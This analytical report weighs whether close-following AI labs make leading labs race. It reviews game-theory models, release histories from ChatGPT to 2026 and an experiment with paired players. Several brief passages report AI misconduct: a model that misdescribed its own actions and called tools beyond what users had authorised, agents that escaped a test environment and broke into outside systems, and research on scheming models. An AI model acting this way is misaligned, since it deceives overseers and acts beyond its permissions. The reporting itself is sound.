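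The model's numbers don't translate into months, and the effect depends on the simplifying assumption that a firm's own progress raises its profit at the same rate whether its rival is near or far. A close race therefore only shortens the wait, whereas in Gan's model it makes the leader more eager to pull ahead.

### Hidden progress

Firms in that model see each other's capabilities at all times. Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the resulting model, after a fixed lag. If both firms have agreed to pace and one cheats by developing at top speed, its rival doesn't notice until the lag is over. By then the cheater has a lead equal to the lag times (1 − *g*). With a six-month lag and *g* = ½, the lead is three months of progress at top speed, and the rival can't catch up because the cheater keeps developing at top speed.

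Pacing fails at low hazard and survives at high hazard, whatever the lag. At intermediate hazard, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and the longest lag it can survive might be zero. The two economists suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator see their unreleased models.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, has a related result for firms that can stop but can't resume. When a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind without its rival following. Fudenberg and Koh also found that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Better monitoring can also backfire at middling levels of trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

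These results seem to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that more information made the race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. Firms that meet repeatedly can use information to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Which effect is stronger for AI labs probably depends on whether they have an agreement to enforce. While all of them are racing, a follower that reveals it has nearly caught up gives the leader a reason to hurry, but once they have agreed to slow down, the same disclosure helps maintain the agreement.

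### How far a monopolist would go

A follower can't be blamed for risks that the leader would have taken alone. *Racing to Ruin* offers a way to separate those risks from the ones a follower adds. In its model, each of two firms advances its technology until it chooses to stop, and the danger at each moment grows with the level of the more advanced firm's technology. Stopping ends the danger, and both firms keep earning from what they have built.

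If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would gain nothing by going further, even if the rival stood still. The lower limit depends on how profitable the technology is in itself, and rivalry raises only the upper limit.

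In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms split a market according to how advanced each one is, and better technology also makes a firm's market larger. With values from their charts, their formulas give a floor of about 1.9 units of development and a ceiling of about 3.5. The danger per unit of time is nearly twice as high at the ceiling as at the floor. For moderate values like these, the equilibrium they computed reaches the ceiling. A close rival therefore makes a large difference in this example, but a monopolist would still go more than half as far. If customers split their spending equally whatever the technology, the floor and ceiling are the same and competition adds no risk.

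Fudenberg and Koh's model favours the critics by assuming that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. A close rival can therefore push the frontier further or leave it unchanged, but can't hold it back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses the boundary case, where the rival's progress has no effect on that gain. This is why the same economists could write one model in which a neck-and-neck rival pushes the frontier outwards and another in which a nearby follower makes it easier to wait.

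### Where the models agree, and what reverses the answer

In all these models, labs that bear only part of the danger tend to go faster, or take less care, than they would if they decided together. Much of this is driven by the reward for coming first, whether it is modelled as enmity, a prize or a first-mover advantage. More labs usually mean more total risk, with narrow exceptions, such as when each lab knows only its own capability and skill counts for far more than corner-cutting.

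In these models, a smaller gap between the leader and its rivals can raise or lower the risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* and in Gan's formula, it gives the leader less room or less reason to be careful. For two firms that can react to each other, it can give the leader more. The effect can also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap reduces risk when the rivals are mildly hostile and increases it when they are bitter enemies. A capable state that hates the leader may gamble because it is behind, so the shared danger falls if it catches up. This seems more relevant to rival governments than to two companies in San Francisco, whose managers lose money if the other wins but don't usually regard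 that as a disaster.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines pacts in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

How quickly a follower can copy the next advance matters as well as how close it is now. Gan considered an ideal form of open source in which all labs publish their capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead by moving faster, so every lab slows to the pace they would choose together, which is 69 months in the three-lab scenario. Instant copying therefore removes the reason to race, but actual followers are slower and still leave the leader a few months of high prices to race for.

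A follower can also learn from what happens to the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe AI now or to test it first and deploy later. A firm that waits sees whether its rival's product causes harm. If the two technologies are alike and testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to let the other go first, and deployment is then slower than would maximize their joint profit. The model formalizes the idea that following can be a form of restraint, although the firm waits to learn from its rival's deployment, not to calm the race.

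If testing is good, the advantage of going first can instead push both firms to deploy too soon. Choi and colleagues found that this becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike. A firm gains most from rushing when both products turn out to be safe, because it then takes customers from a rival that would otherwise have competed on equal terms, and similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. A follower that copies the leader closely may therefore weaken the incentive to rush by catching up fast and shrinking the advantage of going first, but it strengthens that incentive by using the same methods.

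## How labs have reacted when a rival caught up

The clearest evidence that fast-following makes a leader hurry would be a case where a rival caught up with the leader without passing it, and the leader then moved sooner than it had planned. Journalists have covered several episodes since 2022 in which a rival alarmed a lab, but in most of them the rival had either passed that lab or hadn't released anything yet. It also matters whether the alarmed lab released a finished model sooner, built the next one faster or tested less, and outsiders learn about early releases far more often than about faster research.

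### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

According to the Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah, OpenAI was already working on chat products in the autumn of 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, they heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman ordered a competing product as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later, three to four months earlier than the date the company had considered.

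Some OpenAI executives worried that rivals might upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, according to sources in a February 2023 New York Times article carried by Khaleej Times. The sources said the executives also thought that releasing a chatbot early, using an older model, would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. The article did not name the rivals.

The two reports agree on the fear and the two-week deadline, so those details are probably right. The evidence for Anthropic's part comes from anonymous recollections more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The wish for feedback could also have justified an early release without any rival, though it doesn't explain why staff had only two weeks.

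OpenAI's staff don't seem to have thought they were starting a race. According to an account in The Atlantic, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of them were "that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison 2025).

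Many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice ChatGPT's launch, according to The Atlantic. That suggests a thin review, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped tests it would otherwise have run. There is also no sign that OpenAI developed its models faster. ChatGPT used an improved version of GPT-3, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the period OpenAI had planned.

OpenAI brought forward a release because of a rumour that Anthropic would go first. Anthropic had held Claude back partly to avoid this kind of reaction. Critics of fast-following can fairly cite the episode, since OpenAI hurried even though there was no public release to copy or answer. But OpenAI's executives feared being beaten to market, perhaps by a better product, and had no way of knowing that Anthropic meant to wait. A lab that reliably waited for others to release first would not have given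 them that fear.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but only a small number of people could use it. According to a January 2023 New York Times article, LaMDA could rival ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore passed Google in what the public could use, but perhaps not in technical ability.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", an internal alarm that let managers override existing plans. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for strategy meetings. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. An internal presentation described a "Green Lane" review process that pushed employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Development teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how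 much risk it accepted. It kept accuracy and safety as priorities for the chatbot search demonstration but set a lower standard for other products.

The most detailed report on weakened safety review at any lab covers the same months. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. Google scores its products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022 its head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told the group responsible for the company's AI principles that compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but she said a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch.

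In February an employee wrote in an internal forum that Bard, Google's new chatbot, was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. People familiar with the matter said that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an experiment. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

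Google's ethics work had problems before ChatGPT. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute that ended in February 2021, and employees said that most ethics reviews of products were close to voluntary. At least three members of the responsible AI team lost their jobs in January 2023, when Google cut 12,000 positions amid concerns about a slowing economy. OpenAI didn't cause any of that, but Google introduced faster reviews and looser thresholds within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and its managers gave competition as the reason.

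Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues when ChatGPT came out. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, so its alarm may have brought the release forward, but probably only by a few months.

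Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best evidence that a lab under pressure tests less. It is poor evidence about labs that only match a rival, because ChatGPT was far more popular than any existing chatbot and threatened Google's $149 billion search business. Defenders of fast-following predicted that a novel release would cause this kind of reaction. If OpenAI had only matched a successful Google chatbot, Google would have had less reason to panic, though it might still have worried about losing customers.

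### DeepSeek's R1 and the releases OpenAI promised to bring forward

The case closest to pure matching came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. BGR judged in *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* that R1 could match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which had no rival until then. DeepSeek had therefore caught up with what customers could buy from OpenAI, but it was still behind o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had announced the month before and not yet released.

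On 28 January, a day after DeepSeek's R1 had sent technology shares down, OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the model, especially for what DeepSeek could deliver at the price. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reported that he called having a new competitor invigorating and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". This looks like a leader openly saying that it would move faster because a rival had matched it. Altman added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, a remark that TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* also quoted.

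After R1 appeared, Altman promised in a post to bring releases forward, but OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, came out on the schedule it had already given. In December OpenAI had said that o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman said the model was final and would come out in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January. It may have brought other releases forward, but Altman did not name any, and the promise was easy to make at a moment when investors wanted reassurance.

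In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would stay ahead but have "less of a lead" than in the past, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). So he accepted the critics' first premise, that a follower shrinks the lead, and expected the change to last. He also said he thought OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, though not everyone there agreed and it was not the highest priority. If a rival catching up pushes the leader to publish more of its work, that also helps the labs further back.

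None of Altman's remarks concerned safety testing. They support the claim that a leading lab notices when a rival has caught up and wants to be seen to respond, but not that it acted sooner than it otherwise would have.

### OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, it led most rankings except coding on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. On this evidence, Google had passed OpenAI. Gemini's audience was also growing and had reached 650 million monthly users in October.

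On 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, Altman declared his own code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he was redirecting resources to improve ChatGPT faster. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reported that he wanted it to be faster, more reliable and more personalised. OpenAI would delay work on advertising and autonomous agents.

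OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", Fortune (2025) reported. She said the company had been building the model for many months. Her account is believable because in his memo of 1 December, the day the code red was declared, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

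The release date could still have moved by days or weeks. Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone the release so they could improve the model further. If so, the company gave up quality to release sooner, but the reported request was not about safety tests.

GPT-5.2 brought OpenAI roughly level with Google again. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and scored 99% to Gemini's 96% on a mathematics contest, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

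OpenAI had commercial reasons to react that had little to do with the frontier. It hoped to raise another $100 billion and expected nearly $10 billion that year from ChatGPT. The memo moved people towards making a popular product faster and more reliable and, at least briefly, away from autonomous agents. People who worry mainly about unsupervised agents might count that as a small slowdown. The episode is good evidence that a lab will reassign staff when a rival passes it, but it only weakly suggests that this speeds up the lab's research.

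### Coding tools and a cancelled release in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was the rival that worried OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI had put more resources into its coding tool, Codex, and into business software after Claude Code's success. In the first week of February 2026, the companies released competing flagship models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI also introduced Frontier, a platform for AI agents (Fortune, 2026).

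Anthropic had pulled ahead in coding, so this is another case of a follower overtaking the leader. It is also the clearest report of a lab putting more effort into a capability because a rival did well with it. OpenAI might have made the same move without feeling threatened, simply to reach the customers Claude Code had attracted. Labs copy leaders for the same reason. According to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

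Close release dates are weak evidence that one lab made another hurry. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that the safe bet after any Anthropic release was that OpenAI would soon follow, and vice versa. But a lab that releases a notable model every three months has about a 30% chance of releasing one in the four weeks after any given rival launch, by coincidence alone. Labs can also hold a finished model until a rival releases one, so close dates may reflect timing rather than faster work.

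Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the decision by saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on (quoted in Qi 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). No particular rival had just caught up, so the decision was a response to several labs being close together. Anthropic also gave reasons that did not involve rivals. Qi, an economist at the University of Michigan, treats the dropped pledge and OpenAI's code red as the predictable result of a race in which the first to release gains most. But a company losing customers to a better product would have declared a code red whether or not being first mattered.

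In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that it had got worse in two respects in internal tests: it did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, trying to call on outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out.

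OpenAI gave up a release while a strong competitor was level or nearly level with it, so a close rival doesn't always stop a lab from holding a model back. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Its agents had recently escaped a test environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and entered Australian government systems without permission. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been commercially dangerous as well as unsafe. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost less by cancelling the successor than it would have with nothing to sell. The decision covered only one release, so we can't infer from it whether OpenAI slowed the research behind the next model.

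### An experiment with paired players

The company cases have no controlled comparison, and there are too few of them for chance differences to average out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied the same pressure among ordinary people playing for small sums. The study recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and its main analysis covers 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. About 44% of the final group were South African, and the average age was 28.

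Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one other company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development.

| Player A | Player B | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's progress | B's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 step | 1 step |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 step | 1.5 steps |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 steps | 1 step |
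| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 1.5 steps | 1.5 steps |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race averaged nine rounds. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner might then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, and losers faced none.

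Each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player who chose Unsafe more often always wins. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 units plus half the prize, 59 in all. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units in all, barring a setback. With a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of a setback is a ninth of that, 6.7%, so the expected payoff is 103. One Unsafe choice therefore raises the expected payoff by 44 units, which makes it surprising that people chose Safe as often as they did.

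Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than a confirmed preregistered prediction would.

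Falling behind had a modest effect that depended on what the players had just done. A player was one step behind after choosing Unsafe two fewer times than the rival. When both had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113).

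After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses. If the rival had chosen Safe, being one step behind lowers an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 46%. In the simplest version of the analysis, which ignores these combinations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, probably because people inclined to take risks get ahead by taking them.

The rival's last move mattered more. In a simple model, a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it about 70% of the time if the rival had just done so. An analysis closer to the registered plan, which allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, gives 57% and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure therefore reflects differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other. The two researchers warn against treating any of these associations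 as causal, since every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

### What the experiment leaves open about leaders

The experiment is better evidence about followers than about the leaders they catch. Lagging players took somewhat more risk, at least after careful rounds. If labs behave similarly, a lab that wants to be a fast follower may cut corners to catch up, regardless of how it later affects the leader.

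Testing whether a follower makes a leader speed up requires evidence of how a player who is ahead reacts when the gap narrows. The statistical model fits one straight line through all positions, from far behind to far ahead, so it assumes, and cannot test, that losing half a step of a lead has the same effect as falling half a step further behind.

A bigger difficulty is that, under the rules, a lagging player can narrow the gap only by choosing Unsafe while the leader chooses Safe. If the leader then switches to Unsafe, the game can't show whether the cause was the smaller lead or the rival's carelessness. Real followers can catch up safely, because copying a released model is cheaper than inventing it, and defenders of fast-following care about followers with good safeguards. Players tended to match their rival's last move, whether it was Safe or Unsafe. If companies respond to each other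 in the same way, a careful rival might make a leader more cautious.

Every participant always had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show how much difference an additional follower makes. In the game, a careless winner loses about £2 and the loser is unaffected, whereas the AI risks that most worry critics are shared. Company managers might be more careful than the players because an accident could ruin them, or less careful because most of the damage would fall on other people.

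Companies also differ from anonymous players in a twenty-minute game. They have boards, regulators and employees who object, as Google's did, and they can see only part of what a rival has built. Fernández Domingos and Han list most of these limits. The experiment makes it plausible that people in a contest respond to a rival's risk-taking and to losing ground, but its percentages shouldn't be used to forecast what AI labs will do.

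### How strong the record is

Labs have hurried when they feared a rival would beat them. OpenAI released ChatGPT months before the date it had considered, and Google loosened its reviews to get Bard out. People inside both companies gave competition as a reason, and it also appears as a reason in Google's own documents. But neither company was reacting to a rival that had merely caught up, since Anthropic was threatening to release before OpenAI, and OpenAI had already released before Google.

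There is little evidence on how labs react when a rival matches them without passing them, because DeepSeek's R1 is the only clear case. After R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised earlier releases and admitted to a smaller lead, but the only release with a known schedule came out on time. Gemini 3 and Claude Code are different cases because the rival had passed OpenAI on at least one important measure.

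The reported cases may exaggerate how often leaders react, since a lab that ignores a follower doesn't make news. They may also miss some reactions, because companies seldom announce that they have cut safety tests or sped up research on an unreleased model. The critics' argument is mostly about what happens in private. There is almost no public evidence on whether a close rival ever shortened a pause that a leader would otherwise have taken.

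The critics' strongest example is still ChatGPT, which OpenAI hurried to release even though Anthropic meant to hold back. A leader that doesn't know a rival's intentions may assume that a lab trying only to match it is about to pass it. A close follower therefore more likely than not leads the leader to bring some releases forward, by weeks or a few months. The arguments that it also speeds up the research behind those releases, or reduces safety work at a lab that is still ahead, are mostly theoretical.

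## The case for a close follower: no monopoly and a safety-focused voice

A close rival probably makes a leader bring some releases forward. Defenders of fast-following can accept that and still argue that a follower does more good than harm, because it stops one company from having the best AI to itself and, if it takes safety seriously, can improve how the whole industry behaves.

### What a lone leader could do

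The monopoly argument has four premises:

1. Without a close follower, one lab would have the frontier to itself.
2. That lab could overcharge its customers, gather political power and set the pace of AI development with nobody able to challenge it.
3. A rival close behind limits these abuses.
4. The harm this prevents is worse than the harm of a faster race.

AI companies make the argument against monopoly themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Seven months earlier, Altman (2026) warned in *Our principles* of a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence. The argument may be right even though it suits companies that want to keep competing.

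A close follower limits how much the leader can charge. Suppose any lab spends 20 a month to serve a customer, and the leader's model is worth 100 a month to that customer. A rival's model is worth 3 less for each month the rival trails. The rival can't charge less than 20 for long, so the leader can charge up to 20 plus 3 for each month of its lead. Above that price, the customer does better with the rival.

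| Nearest rival | Most the leader can charge |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 12 months behind | 56 |
| 7 months behind | 41 |
| 3 months behind | 29 |
| 1 month behind | 23 |

Even a rival a year behind lowers the price a lot. But the example assumes that the rival's model can do the customer's job, just less well. If only the leader's model can do the job, the leader can charge 100 until the rival catches up.

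A lone leader would have the power to decide who could use its best model and on what terms. Anthropic briefly had this power in 2026, when it chose which partners could use Claude Mythos Preview. If no other lab had been close behind, it could have kept choosing for as long as it liked, and the companies it turned away would have had no other supplier of a comparable model.

A leader may also try to keep rivals from appearing. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduced the email, which came out in Musk v. Altman. OpenAI seems not to have carried out the plan, since it published no new open-weight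 language model until August 2025. Users would have welcomed the free model, so outsiders could easily have missed the motive.

A second lab also lets regulators check the first lab's account of what is feasible. If Lab B runs a safety test in three weeks, Lab A can't credibly claim that the same test takes six months. But a close rival does nothing to stop a leader from going too fast, so the third premise is strong for prices, weaker for power and close to false for speed.

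### Whether one more lab makes the difference

Critics reply that other labs already prevent a monopoly. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were level, and anyone could download an open-weight model about three months behind them. Competing hosts can sell access to such a model at close to its running cost. In the example, another follower one month behind would therefore lower the leader's price only from 29 to 23, compared with a drop from 56 to 23 if the nearest rival were a year behind.

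A follower cannot easily claim both that it prevents a monopoly and that it does not hurry the leader. If it does not hurry the leader because some other lab would be just as close without it, that other lab would also prevent the monopoly. A follower that deserves much credit for preventing a monopoly has usually also shortened the leader's lead considerably.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months in hacking skills, and many American agencies and banks would refuse a Chinese model at any price. For those customers, a second American lab matters more than the three-month gap suggests. The monopoly argument was also stronger in 2023, when GPT-4 had no equal on the market, though Google could presumably have matched it without Anthropic's help.

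Critics also reply that the replacement effect might make a monopolist move more slowly. That could slow AI down without making it safe, since in Fudenberg and Koh's example a lone firm still went more than half as far as two rivals.

A lone leader would also make everyone depend on one company's managers. Suppose each lab has a one in five chance of being reckless, independently of the others. Going from one lab to five raises the chance that at least one lab at the frontier is reckless from 20% to 67%, but lowers the chance that reckless companies hold all the power from 20% to about 0.03%. Having more labs is therefore better for people who mainly fear one bad company ruling everyone, and worse for people who mainly fear an accident that any lab could cause. The fourth premise depends largely on which fear is better founded, and the economics of competition can't settle that.

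### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI proposed the opposite remedy in its 2018 Charter. It feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

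If the nearest rival followed the Charter and stopped competing, the leader's margin would grow to its distance from the third-place lab. The leader would also gain the rival's researchers and perhaps its chips. It could spend the extra months on safety or use the extra people to go faster, and no close rival would be left to object.

The clause would therefore work best when two labs are far ahead of the rest, but it would then produce something close to the monopoly that defenders of followers fear. The same Charter pledged to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI tried to avoid this conflict by limiting its help to a project with good values. But OpenAI itself would have decided whether a rival's values were good, and it stood to lose its business if it decided they were.

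In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The April 2026 principles omit it, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Instead, they contain a softer expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not plainly withdrawn the promise, but it has never publicly invoked it.

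### How a safety-focused lab is meant to change the others

The Charter also contains the germ of the argument that a safety-minded lab needs a place near the front. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's argument is similar. In full, it has four premises:

1. A lab with strong models can do safety research that others can't.
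2. Rivals copy its safety practices.
3. Officials listen to it when they make rules.
4. It keeps its convictions while it competes.

Amodei calls the second of these the race to the top. He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and they may match its practices to attract staff, customers or good press.

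His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" a few such messages make those companies much more interested in the practice. He names no company or practice there, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but rivals' recruiters could confirm or deny his claim.

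A reputation for safety attracts people. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a philanthropic organisation, where he had led a team studying AI risk, to help design Claude's character. His move added to Anthropic's expertise but left one fewer independent expert outside the company. Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself, though he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

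Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a leader, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading. This means a fast follower can keep some of a leader's influence without the acceleration that comes from being ahead.

### Safety research that needs strong models

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Amodei similarly thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

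If he is right, researchers do need strong models. But his comparison also weakens the case Anthropic made in 2023, because by his account a lab that built large models then to study deceptive or uncontrollable AI had little to study yet.

Some of this research spreads to other labs. In December 2022, before it had a product on sale, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. The method trains a model to criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles, then uses the model's own judgements in place of many human ratings. Two years later, DeepSeek credited the method by name in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which is better evidence of influence than timing. DeepSeek also reported that the method raised the model's scores on subjective evaluations, so it had a commercial reason to use it. Safety research that improves products will spread easily, and its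 spread may speed up the race.

Such work can also be done outside a lab. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells no frontier model, has worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming and on how models behave when they know someone is testing them. An outside group can study the leader's models without reducing its lead.

A leader that gives outsiders access to its model decides how much they see and can end that access, whereas no one can cut a lab off from its own model. The research case for a close follower therefore depends on how much access leaders will give.

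### The safety policies that followed Anthropic's

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had done so by early 2025.

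The policies share a structure as well as a date. Each names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds, and commits the company to test for the abilities and add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Companies writing independently might have produced something else, such as a list of banned uses or a fixed safety budget, so the similarity is evidence that the policies had a common source.

Anthropic was not the only source. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic thanked it for its help. The British government also asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, with "responsible capability scaling" as one of the headings. OpenAI therefore had a government request as well as Anthropic's example.

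Anthropic probably contributed something ARC Evals couldn't by showing that a company with models to sell would adopt such a policy, which makes it harder for a rival to call the idea unworkable. But the rivals copied the format and set their own thresholds. OpenAI later added its clause about relaxing safeguards when another developer has weaker ones, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The spread of these policies is good evidence that a practice can spread between labs, but much weaker evidence that it made any of them slower or safer.

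Anthropic was also in a distant second or third place when it published the policy, its most widely copied safety practice. It needed about six more months to match GPT-4.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

A more recent case has better evidence about who influenced whom, because Altman presented his pledge as following Anthropic's. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

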